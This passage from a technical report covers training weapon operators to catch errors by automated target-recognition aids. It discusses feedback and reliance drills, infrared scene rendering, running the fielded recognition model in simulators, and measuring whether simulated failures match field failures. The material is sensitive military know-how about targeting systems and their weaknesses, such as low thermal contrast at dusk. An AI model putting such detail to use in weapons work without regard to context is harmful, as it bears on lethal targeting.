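The failures in these studies were also unusually easy to confirm. In the spacecraft simulation, the readings clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, and in Skitka's studies the gauges were always right. An operator looking at a blurred infrared picture at 2,500 meters may not be able to tell from it that the aid is wrong.

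The experiments can show that people check the aid more after seeing it fail. Their biggest gap is that they can't show whether people learn to check it in the situations where it is likely to fail, because the researchers chose when the aid would fail and did not tie its failures to a condition that participants could learn to recognize.

People can probably learn this to some extent. In another part of the driving experiment, drivers took over more often and spent less time on their videos in heavy rain, when the car also swerved slightly and they believed they could lose money. But low thermal contrast at dusk is a less obvious sign of danger than rain, at least to a beginner, so trainees will need help to connect it with the aid's errors.

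### Choices for a course designer

The most obvious way to help trainees is to give them feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analyzed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 of them included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its output and people got feedback, the two together tended to do better than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. When people got explanations without feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by about the same amount. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

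This is only a correlation, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment. But it suggests that instructors should do more than say a label was wrong. They could replay the picture and point out the missing turret or the faint contrast, so that trainees know what to look for next time. Instructors can do this after every judgment in drills, but should wait until the end of a realistic exercise.

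Refresher training could include reliance drills, which test whether staff recognize mistakes in AI advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes these drills, with healthcare as its main example, but doesn't test them. A military unit could run them in an embedded simulator, with new errors each time, but shouldn't plant false targets in a weapon that is ready to fire.

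| Choice | Reasonable starting point | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling or showing | Explain where and why the aid errs, then let trainees experience it | Fairly good for showing, from the Berlin experiments; Skitka found that teaching about bias reduced only one kind of error |
| Mix of failures | Include both missed targets and wrong labels | Small process-control experiments that mostly agree |
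| Rate | Use more of the difficult scenes in drills, and a realistic rate in full exercises | Mostly reasoning; He and colleagues give a weak warning against very high rates |
| Feedback | Show what was there and which clue gave the error away | A correlation across studies, from Berger and colleagues |
| Refresher interval | Start with a short interval, and lengthen it only if operators keep catching new errors | None beyond one week |

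## Running the fielded recognition model on rendered sensor imagery

A trainer with the model in the loop runs the weapon's own recognition model on rendered imagery, meaning sensor pictures that a computer calculates from a model of the scene, the atmosphere and the sensor. The recognition model makes its own mistakes, so course designers cannot set the rate and mix of errors as they can with a scripted aid, which errs on command.

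A trainer that runs the fielded model on rendered imagery could expose weaknesses that a scriptwriter might not think of. When a gunner zooms in or moves the vehicle, the model processes the new view and may change its label. Exposing these weaknesses only helps if the model fails on rendered images for the same reasons it would fail on real ones.

### From a warm tank to a box on the screen

To render an enemy tank parked 2,500 meters away at dusk, for example, the simulator has to calculate what an infrared camera would record. A shortcut at any step of that calculation can add or remove errors in the recognition model's output.

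Rendering a sensor image starts with the shapes of the tank and the terrain. If each pixel covers a tenth of a milliradian, the front of a tank 3.5 meters wide is 14 pixels across at 2,500 meters and 70 pixels across at 500 meters, so small parts matter mainly at close range. Designers often leave the ground unchanged during an exercise, but real vehicles churn it up and expose soil at a different temperature. DEVCOM Soldier Center's *Training and Simulation Portfolio Overview* (2026) sets the US Army a goal of adding such changes to its terrain models within three minutes.

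Calculating surface temperature is probably the hardest step. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues explain in *VisionSIM* (2026) that a thermal image depends on sunlight, contact and heat flow over the preceding minutes to hours, which ordinary graphics software doesn't calculate. To render the tank at dusk, the simulation needs to include how much sun fell on the armor that afternoon and when the engine last ran.

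Many simulators assign fixed temperatures to objects instead. *TRR* (2026) lists two used in robotics: Gazebo, where the user sets an object's temperature, and Stonefish, which uses a preset surface texture. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) adjusts each object's thermal appearance by hand and places it on a real thermal background. This is a reasonable way to produce images for training a model, but it can make a simulator teach operators the wrong lesson. If a designer sets a tank five degrees warmer than the soil, it stays five degrees warmer all day. The model then never loses the tank at dusk, when a real tank and the soil can reach the same temperature, and trainees wrongly learn to trust the model at that hour.

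Next comes the air, which absorbs part of the tank's radiation and adds some of its own, as *A System for the Generation of Synthetic Wide Area Aerial Surveillance Imagery* (2018) explains. If the air absorbs the same share over every kilometer, the temperature difference that reaches the camera is roughly

Δ*T* × e^(−*βR*)

where Δ*T* is the real difference between the tank and its background, *R* is the distance in kilometers and *β* is larger in humid or hazy air. Suppose the tank is 2 degrees warmer than its background and the camera's noise is equivalent to 0.05 degrees. In fairly clear air, with *β* = 0.3, a difference of 0.94 degrees reaches the camera, or 19 times the noise. In haze, with *β* = 1, it is 0.16 degrees, or about 3 times the noise. A simulator that leaves out the air would show the tank at 40 times the noise in both cases, and the model would probably find it far too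 easily.

The camera's lens then blurs the picture slightly, and the detector adds noise. Some of that noise is random, and some appears as faint stripes or spots because pixels differ slightly in their response. A common shortcut is to add random noise evenly across a sharp picture.

The camera also processes the image, correcting for uneven pixel response and adjusting its gain, which determines how warm a surface must be to appear white. If a burning truck comes into view, automatic gain control may darken everything else, and the model may stop detecting a tank that hasn't changed. A simulator that gives each object a fixed shade of gray can't reproduce this effect.

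Compression matters mostly for drones, which radio their video to the ground. It discards fine detail, which can include a target only a dozen pixels wide. In a tank, the model can process uncompressed video straight from the camera. A simulator can therefore leave out compression for the tank, but leaving it out for the drone makes the recognition model look better than it is.

The model searches each frame, a tracker links its detections over time, and the display shows those that pass a threshold. A training simulator needs the real version of all three. Without the tracker, trainees might see flickering detection boxes that would be steady in the real vehicle.

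### Game engines and physics-based renderers

A game engine such as Unreal draws a believable scene many times a second. *Temporal IR Energy Maps for Synthetic Virtual Training* (Kider, Faulk and colleagues, 2018) points out that game engines concentrate on red, green and blue light and ignore or greatly simplify infrared. A physics-based renderer calculates how much radiation each surface sends to the detector. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), most infrared simulation tools build the scene with ordinary graphics software, then use physics libraries to model everything between the source of the radiation and the detector.

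A physics-based renderer is the better starting point for running the recognition model in the simulator, because it produces low contrast at dusk from its heat calculation, without an artist having to remember to add it. Such renderers have often been too slow for live training, although the survey lists at least one that runs in real time.

Kider and colleagues combined stored and live rendering in a prototype for Air Force intelligence analysts, who had been training largely on recorded video. Their software calculates maps of the light from the terrain at different times of day, with extra maps around dawn and dusk. During the exercise, Unreal loads these maps and draws only the most important vehicles live. The prototype used just 43 materials, and its stored maps covered visible and near-infrared light, not the much longer wavelengths that objects emit as heat and thermal cameras record.

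Maps calculated in advance also can't include changes the trainees cause, such as ground heated by a burning vehicle. *Physics-Based Real-Time Dynamic Generation of Temporal Energy Maps for Virtual Training* (Lappano, Kider and Faulk) describes a later version that generates the maps while the simulation runs.

### Why a convincing picture can be useless to a model

People recognize a tank by its outline and surroundings, and they hardly notice grain or small differences in brightness. A neural network computes its output from pixel values, so patterns people don't notice can change the result. If a renderer leaves out lens blur, the picture may look excellent to a gunner, but the model receives edges sharper than any in its training data and might detect every tank or none.

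Some differences between rendered and real imagery don't show on the gunner's screen. A 14-bit camera distinguishes 16,384 levels of brightness, while an 8-bit display shows 256. A simple linear conversion turns every 64 camera levels into one shade of gray, so a rendered surface could be dozens of levels off and look right. A model that works on the camera's original signal would still receive the error. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) cites work by Javidnia showing that the way software converts 16-bit thermal images to 8 bits can materially affect detection.

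Conversely, scenery that looks fake to a gunner, such as identical trees and flat grass, may make no difference to the model if the pixels on and around the tank have the right values.

A training simulator has to use a single image that works for both the gunner and the model. If the model received a physically accurate image and the gunner saw a prettier one, a tank too faint for the model to detect might stand out clearly on the gunner's screen. Trainees would then find the model's mistakes much easier to catch than they are in combat.

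### Choices for the engineers

The trainer can use the weapon's own computer or run a copy of its software on an ordinary one. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) calls the first arrangement processor-in-the-loop testing. The simulator sends data to the real processor in the usual format, and the processor's output changes what happens next in the simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds other real parts, such as sensors. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a version Nvidia built for driverless cars, in which one server renders the sensor data and a second contains the car's real computer.

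A copy of the recognizer is cheaper and may be good enough. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reran simulated drives with the same driving software. The score for a single drive varied with a standard deviation of 12 points on the same model of graphics processor and 16 points across different models, but the average over all the drives hardly changed. A copied recognizer might likewise make errors at different moments than the original, but about as often. If developers have shrunk the neural network to fit the vehicle's processor, as they sometimes do, the trainer would need the shrunken version.

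Engineers can run a simulated raw detector signal through the camera's own software, or they can imitate that processing and give the model finished images. Using the raw signal is safer if the manufacturer will supply the software, because gain control is difficult to imitate.

A simulator can also project an infrared scene into a real camera. Doolittle Institute's *Research Area 4* lists both scene projection and scene injection among the methods for testing the seekers that guide munitions. Projection uses the real lens and detector, but an uneven projector can add patterns that aren't in the scene. Projection makes more sense for a test laboratory than for a classroom.

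**Frame rate and delay.** If the trainer delivers fewer frames per second than the real camera, targets move further between frames and the tracker may lose them. Delay makes the boxes drawn around targets appear in the wrong place. When a turret turns at 20 degrees a second, a box that appears 0.1 seconds late is two degrees off, or 87 meters at a distance of 2,500 meters. The simulator in *VLG-Drive* avoided this problem by waiting for the driving software to respond, but a trainer can't pause the battle for every frame.

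Instructors will want to give two gunners the same test, but identical simulator settings do not guarantee identical runs. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports five runs of one test with the same settings in CARLA, a driving simulator based on Unreal. They produced two outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) found that objects in the driving simulator CARLA strayed by up to 59 centimeters from their average path. The deviation stayed within one centimeter only if the computer ran at 75 percent of capacity or less and the test ended at the first collision. Rounding can contribute to such variation because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the result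 slightly. The same numbers added in the same order round the same way every time. In a weapon trainer, a change that small could move a recognition score from 0.501 to 0.499 and, if the threshold is 0.5, remove the box drawn around an object.

Two gunners wouldn't see the same errors even if the software were perfectly repeatable, because they would point the sight in slightly different directions. Instructors can compare gunners over many errors, or go back to scripted errors when every gunner has to face the same test.

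**Logging.** The trainer should save the frames the model received, its scores, the tracker's output, the display and the operator's actions, all timestamped from the same clock. It should include scores below the display threshold, because they distinguish a tank the model almost detected from one it missed completely. Uncompressed video from a camera with 640 by 512 pixels and two bytes per pixel takes up about 71 gigabytes an hour at 30 frames per second.

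The log must also record the ground truth, meaning what was really in the scene. The simulator has this information but must hide it from the trainee and the aid. If the tracker accidentally uses true positions, for example, its boxes will be unrealistically steady.

If the recognition model is classified, only approved staff could use the simulator, and only in secure rooms. The company that built the model may also own it, and a license to use it in vehicles may not cover simulators.

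The F-35 fighter is an example of how long disputes over software rights can take to settle. Its pilots practise in the Joint Simulation Environment, where the simulated cockpits run the jet's own software in a package called F-35 in a Box. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said in 2017 that it had paid for parts of the software and wanted license fees. The program office replied that the government had already funded all of it.

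The two sides settled the dispute for operational testing, but in mid-2023 they were still negotiating over newer software that was already going into jets. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced an agreement in April 2024, about seven years after the dispute began. A military that wants a recognition model in its trainers should secure the rights to the model and its later versions when it buys the aid.

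### The nearest existing trainers

No armed force appears to have publicly described a trainer in which operators work with a fielded recognition model running on rendered imagery. The Joint Simulation Environment is the closest, since it runs a weapon's real software for its future users. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* reports that 820 F-35 pilots trained there in fiscal 2024. Its GRID program calculates in real time how radio and infrared signals travel, accounting for clouds and mountains. The article doesn't mention a learned recognition model.

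The F-35 also shows that running the real software doesn't guarantee a realistic simulator. In August 2020 the program office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the jet's capabilities, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. Aviation Week reports that testers found several major deficiencies in F-35 in a Box, which took a few years to fix. For more frequent practice, the Navy is developing a smaller simulator called FENIX ("F-35 Emulated Non-Operational Flight Program Interoperability Experience"; NTSA, 2025), which emulates the flight software instead of running it.

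The US Army seems further from having such a trainer. The Soldier Center's June 2026 overview covers embedded training, terrain and automated assessment, but it lists no trainer that runs a recognition model. Skelley (2026) reports in *Lab integrates collective trainer architecture in rapid prototype success* that Army engineers spent 90 days reworking the collective trainer for Apache helicopter crews, and that better sensor views and capabilities were still only planned in August 2026. The virtual ATLAS gunner's station from 2020 looked much like a trainer that runs a recognition model, but its staff controlled the aid's performance themselves.

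Other projects have some of the parts. According to Halldale Group, the contractor that linked Unreal to OneSAF made a plug-in that lets Unreal projects join a OneSAF network. In principle, a recognition model could then process pictures of a battle that OneSAF controls. *Virtual Reality Framework for Design and Evaluation of Multispectral Computer Vision Algorithms* (2022) describes a virtual world for designing and evaluating recognition software together with the augmented-reality displays that soldiers would wear, but it doesn't train operators. Tiltan's SILOS, a commercial product that Halldale's *Taking Field Trials Into the Simulation Lab* reported in December 2026, doesn't train operators either. It connects AI software or hardware to a synthetic environment in real time so that engineers can test the AI before field trials.

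Breaking Defense reported in December 2025 that BAE Systems uses its VBS4 simulation engine to create training images for the recognition model it was putting on Bradleys. Running that model in a VBS4 trainer would be convenient, but trainees might see fewer errors than they would in the field, because a model trained on VBS4 images may do better on them than on real ones. A trainer for this model should use imagery from a different renderer, or at least vehicles and terrain that the model's developers kept out of the training set.

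### Grading mistakes that nobody planned

When the model makes a mistake on its own, the instructor has to know immediately and then judge whether the trainee could have noticed. Otherwise, the instructor might praise a trainee for quickly engaging a farm truck that the model misidentified as a target.

The simulator can detect the recognition aid's errors largely on its own. It has the true position of every object, so it can calculate where each one appears in the image and compare this with the aid's boxes. A box with nothing in it is a false alarm. A tank with no box counts as a miss only if enough of the tank is visible, so the software also needs a count of its visible pixels, which a renderer can supply by labeling every pixel with the object it belongs to. The software should ignore errors that last only a frame or two, or the instructor will get constant alerts about boxes that nobody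 had time to read.

Determining whether the operator could have noticed is much harder. The instructor can make a rough estimate immediately from the target's size, contrast and time on screen. For a better estimate, staff could show the same clip without the aid's label to ten experienced gunners and give them as long as the trainee had. If eight identify the truck, the trainee had a fair chance. If only two do, the picture alone wasn't enough, and the instructor should ask whether the trainee could have used another camera or called another crew.

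| | Operator accepts the label | Operator rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, with a clue the operator could find | A mistake; replay the clue | A good decision; ask which clue gave the error away |
| Wrong label, with no clue the operator could find | A limit of the equipment, which the trainee shouldn't lose marks for | Luck or general distrust; ask for the reason |
| Correct label | A good decision if the operator checked it | Good advice lost |

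The military would have to build much of this. According to DEVCOM Soldier Center, most reviews after exercises rely on what instructors observed and on limited performance data, which makes feedback inconsistent. The center is researching tools that combine the data automatically.

Instructors can also prepare by running the model on thousands of rendered scenes overnight, without trainees. If it mislabels one object in 50, it will make about 200 errors in 10,000 objects. Experienced gunners can rate these errors, and the instructor can build exercises around the useful ones. The trainee's choice of view may still change how the model labels an object, so the live checks remain necessary.

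None of these checks can detect an error that the renderer caused. If the model misses a tank because the renderer made its engine too cold, the simulator will correctly record a miss. A careful trainee may find the tank and get full marks, but learn to watch for a mistake that the model doesn't make with real tanks.

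## Testing whether the model fails in simulation as it does in the field

When a recognition model misses a rendered tank, either the model has a weakness or the renderer drew the tank badly. According to *Synscapes* (2018), which introduced a set of computer-generated street scenes, it can be difficult or impossible to tell which is the cause from the simulation alone. To find out, a team has to run the same model on a real scene and a rendered copy of it, then compare the mistakes.

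Few studies have tested whether a model makes the same errors in simulation as in the field. Most research on rendered images is about whether they can be used to train a model, and a renderer can be good for training while still showing operators different errors from the ones they will see in the field.

### How rendered and real infrared pictures differ

*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (August 2026) provides some of the most detailed measurements. Researchers from an Estonian company and the Dutch research organization TNO made 20,000 artificial infrared pictures of drones and compared them with 3,000 real ones. They used an image generator to draw the backgrounds and ordinary 3D software to add glowing drones. They stress that this was not an accurate heat simulation. A physics-based renderer should therefore do better, but it has to get the same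 things right.

A real drone is hot in some places and cool in others, but the artificial drones glowed almost evenly. The strength of the edges between brighter and darker areas within the drone's outline varied more than four times as much in the real pictures as in the artificial ones.

**Dynamic range.** A real camera's gain control stretches a narrow band of temperatures over the 256 shades of the display. If the scene fills only 100 levels, some shades stay empty, and a chart of how often each shade occurs looks jagged. The artificial pictures had much smoother charts. This was the largest difference the researchers measured between the real and artificial pictures, at 1.24 standard deviations.

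Noise and texture were the easiest to fix. After the researchers added random noise and blur to some of the artificial pictures, the typical texture of the whole image came close to that of real pictures.

Real thermal backgrounds often fade to flat gray as everything in view reaches a similar temperature, but the artificial ones kept crisp leaves and rough ground. Other rendered scenes have too little clutter because they lack things that nobody thought to model, such as the printed letters that fooled Lenhard and colleagues' drone detectors.

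The drone study's software also made a drone brighter when the background was darker, so that the drone always stood out. In a trainer, this would hide the same failures at dusk as giving a tank a fixed temperature would.

The real datasets also differed a lot from each other, because each camera has its own detector and gain control. A comparison with real imagery is therefore only useful if the imagery comes from the type of camera the weapon uses.

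### What image statistics miss

Pixel statistics like these are quick to compute and can show an engineer what to repair, but they don't show how the model will respond. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) points out that some changes too small for pixel measures to register still change a network's output a lot.

Feature distances compare pictures at a higher level. An engineer runs both sets of pictures through a neural network trained on something else, usually everyday photographs, and records the network's internal values, called features. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is then

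FID = |*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₛ|² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ₛ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ₛ)^½)

where *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₛ are the average features of the real and simulated pictures, *Σ*ᵣ and *Σ*ₛ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The result is zero if the averages and the variation match. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the features without reducing them to averages and variation.

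Neither distance uses the weapon's recognition model or compares individual pairs of pictures, so two sets of pictures could have an FID near zero even if the model fails on different scenes in each.

The evidence is mixed on whether feature distances are still useful. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, found that a driving model's detections on rendered images agreed better with its detections on real ones when the FID was low. In the drone study, however, detectors did better when ordinary color photographs of birds were added to the artificial training images, even though this moved the training set further from real thermal imagery.

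Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues report a similar puzzle from TNO in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*. When they plotted the features that one of their vehicle detectors computed, the simulated and real images formed clearly separate clusters, yet the detector still performed well on real images.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, show that a model's answers on real and simulated images can agree less when the simulated images are closer to the intended style. They used ten image generators to redraw 96 street photographs in the style of a computer-drawn dataset, and gave both versions to fixed driving models. For a model that marked the road surface, the answers on the two versions overlapped least (0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1) with the generator whose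 pictures came closest to the intended style, and most (0.58) with the generator that made the worst pictures.

Safaei and colleagues also estimated which parts of a picture each model relied on by searching for the smallest change that would shift its output. Models often gave similar answers on both versions of a picture while relying on different parts. This matters for training because a model that recognizes a real tank by its hot engine and a rendered one by its sharp outline will fail under different conditions in simulation than in the field. The estimates are uncertain, though, because two estimation methods ranked the generators differently for two of the three models.

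Image statistics are therefore useful for finding bad renderings early, but they can't show that a trainer produces the right errors.

### Why training experiments answer a different question

Most experiments with military targets train a model on simulated images and test it on real ones. They usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the targets, draws boxes around them more accurately and gives fewer false alarms.

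In the drone study, the researchers trained three families of detectors. In two of them, detectors trained only on the 20,000 artificial pictures did no better than detectors trained on 100 real ones. The exception was the third family, which learned almost nothing from real images alone. The best results came from training on artificial pictures first and real ones afterwards, with a top score of 0.72.

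Heslinga and colleagues used simulated pictures, 800 for each of 15 types of military vehicle, to train detectors to tell the types apart, then tested them on 449 real photographs. One detector scored 0.34. Adding two real photographs per type to the training set raised its score to 0.56, and adding 24 per type raised it to 0.76.

Radar images give a better idea of how much the simulator matters. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used two simulators of synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes received by a moving aircraft. One simulator, MOCEM, finds the flat plates and corners in a vehicle's shape and calculates the echo of each. The other, Salsa, traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. The researchers hoped that the two simulators' simplifications would offset each other. A model trained on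 images from both correctly identified the vehicle in almost 88 percent of real images, which covered ten vehicle types. An earlier team that used MOCEM alone had reached almost 71 percent, but with a different training method.

In *Real-data performance evaluation of Unreal Engine synthetic IR data*, Nadell, Spell and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a large dataset of infrared images from the Unreal game engine and tested them on real infrared images. They also drew up guidelines for how much to vary the type, position and size of targets. In a companion paper, *Real-data performance evaluation of composite synthetic IR data*, Spell, Nadell and colleagues (2023) combined real and synthetic imagery and reported a notable improvement over earlier synthetic approaches.

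The recognition model in a training simulator has already learned from real data, so the simulator needs to be tested for whether the model fails on rendered copies of the scenes where it fails in reality.

A good score in a training experiment can mislead in either direction. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) describes a test with matching real and simulated pictures of a laboratory. A detector trained on real pictures performed almost the same on both sets, while one trained on simulated pictures showed a large gap between them. A tester who looked only at the second detector would have rejected a simulation that worked well for the first.

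Unrealistic simulated data can also train a model well. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared images from angles missing from its real training data. Its score rose from 94.6 to 96.1 percent after they made some parts of the simulated vehicles more realistic and others less so. Camus and colleagues likewise varied the noise at random and deleted some of the strongest radar echoes, so that their model would learn not to depend on them. An operator who practised on such pictures would see errors caused by the engineers' deliberate changes.

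### Running a real-trained model on copies of real scenes

In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) state the requirement that an algorithm that detects an object poorly in a real photo should also detect it poorly in the synthetic copy. They matched each rock in real pictures of a lunar test terrain with its rendered counterpart, measured how well a detector's box fitted each one, and averaged the differences. A general-purpose model of how surfaces reflect light gave a difference of 0.23. A model developed for planetary soil did worse, at 0.32, so more specialized physics doesn't always bring a simulation closer to reality.

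The fullest tests come from research on driverless cars. Lindström and colleagues used a neural network to reconstruct scenes from recorded drives in three dimensions. They then rendered views that were not in the network's training data but for which they had real photographs. They ran three detectors, all trained on real images, on both the renderings and the photographs. The agreement score in the table would be 100 if a detector reported exactly the same objects in both.

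| Detector | mAP on real images (%) | mAP on rendered copies (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

The object detectors PETR and BEVFormer performed almost equally well on real images, but BEVFormer performed far better on the same rendered images. A renderer can therefore be realistic enough for one model but not for another, so a military has to test it with the model it fields.

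Agreement also fell with distance, although the study covered only objects up to 50 meters away. The researchers left out drives at night or in heavy rain, when operators would particularly want to practise, because the method couldn't reproduce lens flare and water spray.

Results for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, look much better. *LiDARsim* (2020) reports that a detector trained on real scans scored 91.5 percent on real test scans and 90.2 percent on simulated copies. For 94.7 percent of vehicles, the detector either found the vehicle in both versions or missed it in both.

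Even that doesn't show how many of the misses matched, because vehicles that the detector finds every time raise the figure. If the detector missed 10 percent of vehicles in each version, 94.7 percent agreement would mean that nearly three-quarters of the real misses recurred in simulation. If it missed 5 percent in each, fewer than half would have recurred.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) reports tests of a robot arm and a digital copy of it, each running its own separately trained control program. The overall mix of failures was similar, but paired real and simulated attempts had the same outcome only 66 percent of the time. When both attempts failed, they failed in the same way in only 47 percent of cases. Some of the mismatch may come from training the two programs separately, which a weapon simulator would avoid by running the same model as the weapon.

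Some causes of failure do carry over well from synthetic to real images. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) measured how a recognizer's performance changed when one car covered part of another, in both real photographs and synthetic images. The rank correlation between the effects in the two sets was 0.91, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Renderers probably reproduce which object hides another more accurately than how warm each object is.

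None of these studies tested a fielded targeting model or infrared imagery, so it is still unknown how well such a model's failures recur in simulation.

### Similar accuracy, different failures

Suppose a team records 400 real scenes, renders a copy of each and runs the recognition model on both.

| | Fails on the rendered copy | Succeeds on the rendered copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the real scene | 15 | 45 | 60 |
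| Succeeds on the real scene | 35 | 305 | 340 |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The model is right on 85 percent of the real scenes and 87.5 percent of the rendered ones, so its overall accuracy looks similar. It has the same outcome on both scenes in 320 of the 400 pairs, or 80 percent.

Failure overlap is the share of real failures that recur on the rendered copies. Here it is 15 out of 60, or 25 percent. The model fails on 50 of the 400 copies, so if these failures were unrelated to the real ones, the expected overlap would be 12.5 percent. An overlap of twice that is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the renderer reproduces some of what makes the model fail in the field.

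The simulator would still train operators poorly. Of the 50 failures that trainees could see, 35 (70 percent) are artifacts of the renderer, because they occur on scenes where the real model succeeds. Trainees would also never see 45 of the real model's 60 failures.

Breaking the results down by condition shows whether any part of the simulator is usable. The following numbers add up to the same totals.

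| Condition | Pairs | Real failures | Rendered failures | Shared | Failure overlap | Artifacts among rendered failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 150 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 17% | 90% |
| Dusk | 100 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 11% | 50% |
| Rain | 70 | 6 | 20 | 1 | 17% | 95% |
| Target partly hidden | 80 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 25% |

This renderer handles partly hidden targets fairly well, but it makes the model look far too reliable at dusk and much too unreliable in rain.

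A trainer must at least match the model's failure rates in the field. If the model lost 36 percent of targets at dusk in both the real and the simulated scenes, trainees would learn to be careful at dusk, even if different tanks disappeared in each. That would be enough to teach operators when to check, but drills on what to look for also need a high overlap in the scenes where the model fails. Otherwise, the clues in the rendered picture might have nothing to do with the model's mistakes in the field.

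### A test procedure

The team should first choose conditions in which it expects the model to fail, based on gaps in the training data and any field records. It should include scenes without targets, or the test won't measure false alarms. It should settle the list before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to redraw the categories around the failures that match between simulation and the field.

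Collecting the pairs is the most expensive step. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) describe a good way to do it in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*. They recorded the GPS positions of driverless race cars in Las Vegas 20 times a second and replayed the same laps in a simulator with a model of the track. An army could do this with recorded vehicle positions from its training centers, but for infrared it would also need records of the weather, the ground temperature and when each engine was running.

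The team should keep some pairs for the final test and not show them to the engineers who tune the renderer. Camus and colleagues describe SAMPLE, a public set of paired radar images whose makers used detailed knowledge of the measured vehicles to match the simulated images to the real ones. Models trained on the simulated images identified almost 95 percent of the real ones, but only 66 percent in a slightly less favorable test. The team should also count each pass of a vehicle as one scene, because neighboring video frames are nearly identical and counting them separately would make the sample look bigger than it is.

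The team then runs the fielded model on both versions and calculates failure overlap and the share of artifacts for each condition. A failure should count as shared only if the model makes the same error on both versions. If the model misses a real truck but labels the rendered one a tank, trainees would practise the wrong response.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) proposes ignoring differences between synthetic and real data that don't affect safety, such as the imperfect outline of a pedestrian 200 meters from a slow car. That is sensible for a car, but a tank gunner may have to identify a target from a small, distant outline alone.

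Even a perfect renderer wouldn't reach 100 percent overlap, because some targets are so close to the model's detection threshold that a little noise can change the result. The team can measure this effect by recording some scenes twice. If only 80 percent of the failures on the first recording recur on the second, the team can't expect a renderer to reproduce more than about 80 percent of them.

None of these studies connects a level of overlap with what trainees learn, so any threshold is a judgment. A reasonable starting point is an overlap of at least 50 percent, with artifacts making up no more than a third of the rendered failures. Most of the errors that trainees see would then be real.

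Small samples make the overlap hard to measure precisely. In the example, the overlap for partly hidden targets is 75 percent, but with only 12 real failures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 91 percent. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take about 72 real failures, or 480 pairs at the same failure rate. On a clear day, when the model fails on only 4 percent of scenes, collecting 72 failures would take about 1,800 pairs.

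The team should require the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) uses a more lenient rule, under which a simulated condition counts as consistent with reality if the interval for the difference between the two includes zero. That rule works for comparing simulators that all get the same number of trials. In a trainer's test, it would reward a contractor for collecting less data, because a small sample gives a wide interval that nearly always includes zero.

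The trainer should stop running the model on rendered imagery in every condition that fails the test. In the example, that would rule out clear days, dusk and rain. Partly hidden targets would need more data before a decision. The course can still cover the failed conditions with replayed recordings or scripted errors, as long as those are based on real test results.

### What can narrow the gap

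Better physics is the most direct remedy. Jungerman and colleagues built a digital copy of a commercial lidar and reduced its range error by about 1.5 meters after modeling glare and the sensor's response to light. Huch and colleagues found that detectors trained on simulated scans scored about 14 percent lower on real ones, and that a simple noise model narrowed the gap. In the larger lidar study *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues aim for a simulation in which the whole driving system behaves exactly as it would in reality. They list motion blur, material reflectance and accurate shapes among the effects that matter.

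Better physics can carry over to scenes nobody has recorded. But the lunar rocks show that a more specialized model can also make things worse, so the team has to repeat the test after every attempted improvement.

**Style transfer** uses a neural network to make rendered pictures look more like real ones. It can add camera effects that are hard to calculate, but the network needs real examples. Camus and colleagues report that one common kind of network could not improve pictures of vehicle types missing from its training, which is a serious drawback for new enemy vehicles. Even if the pictures look right, the network could have removed the faint contrast that caused the real failure, or added contrast that was never there.

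**Real backgrounds with inserted targets** avoid the need to render trees, soil and sky. In a similar approach, Heslinga and colleagues placed simulated unexploded munitions in real sonar recordings of the seabed, trained a classifier on them and tested it on real objects. The classifier did almost as well on the real objects when the data took the form of sonar images, but much worse when the same kind of data showed how strongly an object echoed at each frequency and angle. Inserted targets may therefore suit one model and not another. In infrared, the software also has to add the target's effects on its surroundings, such as warm ground under the engine, and the gunner can't move far from where the camera stood.

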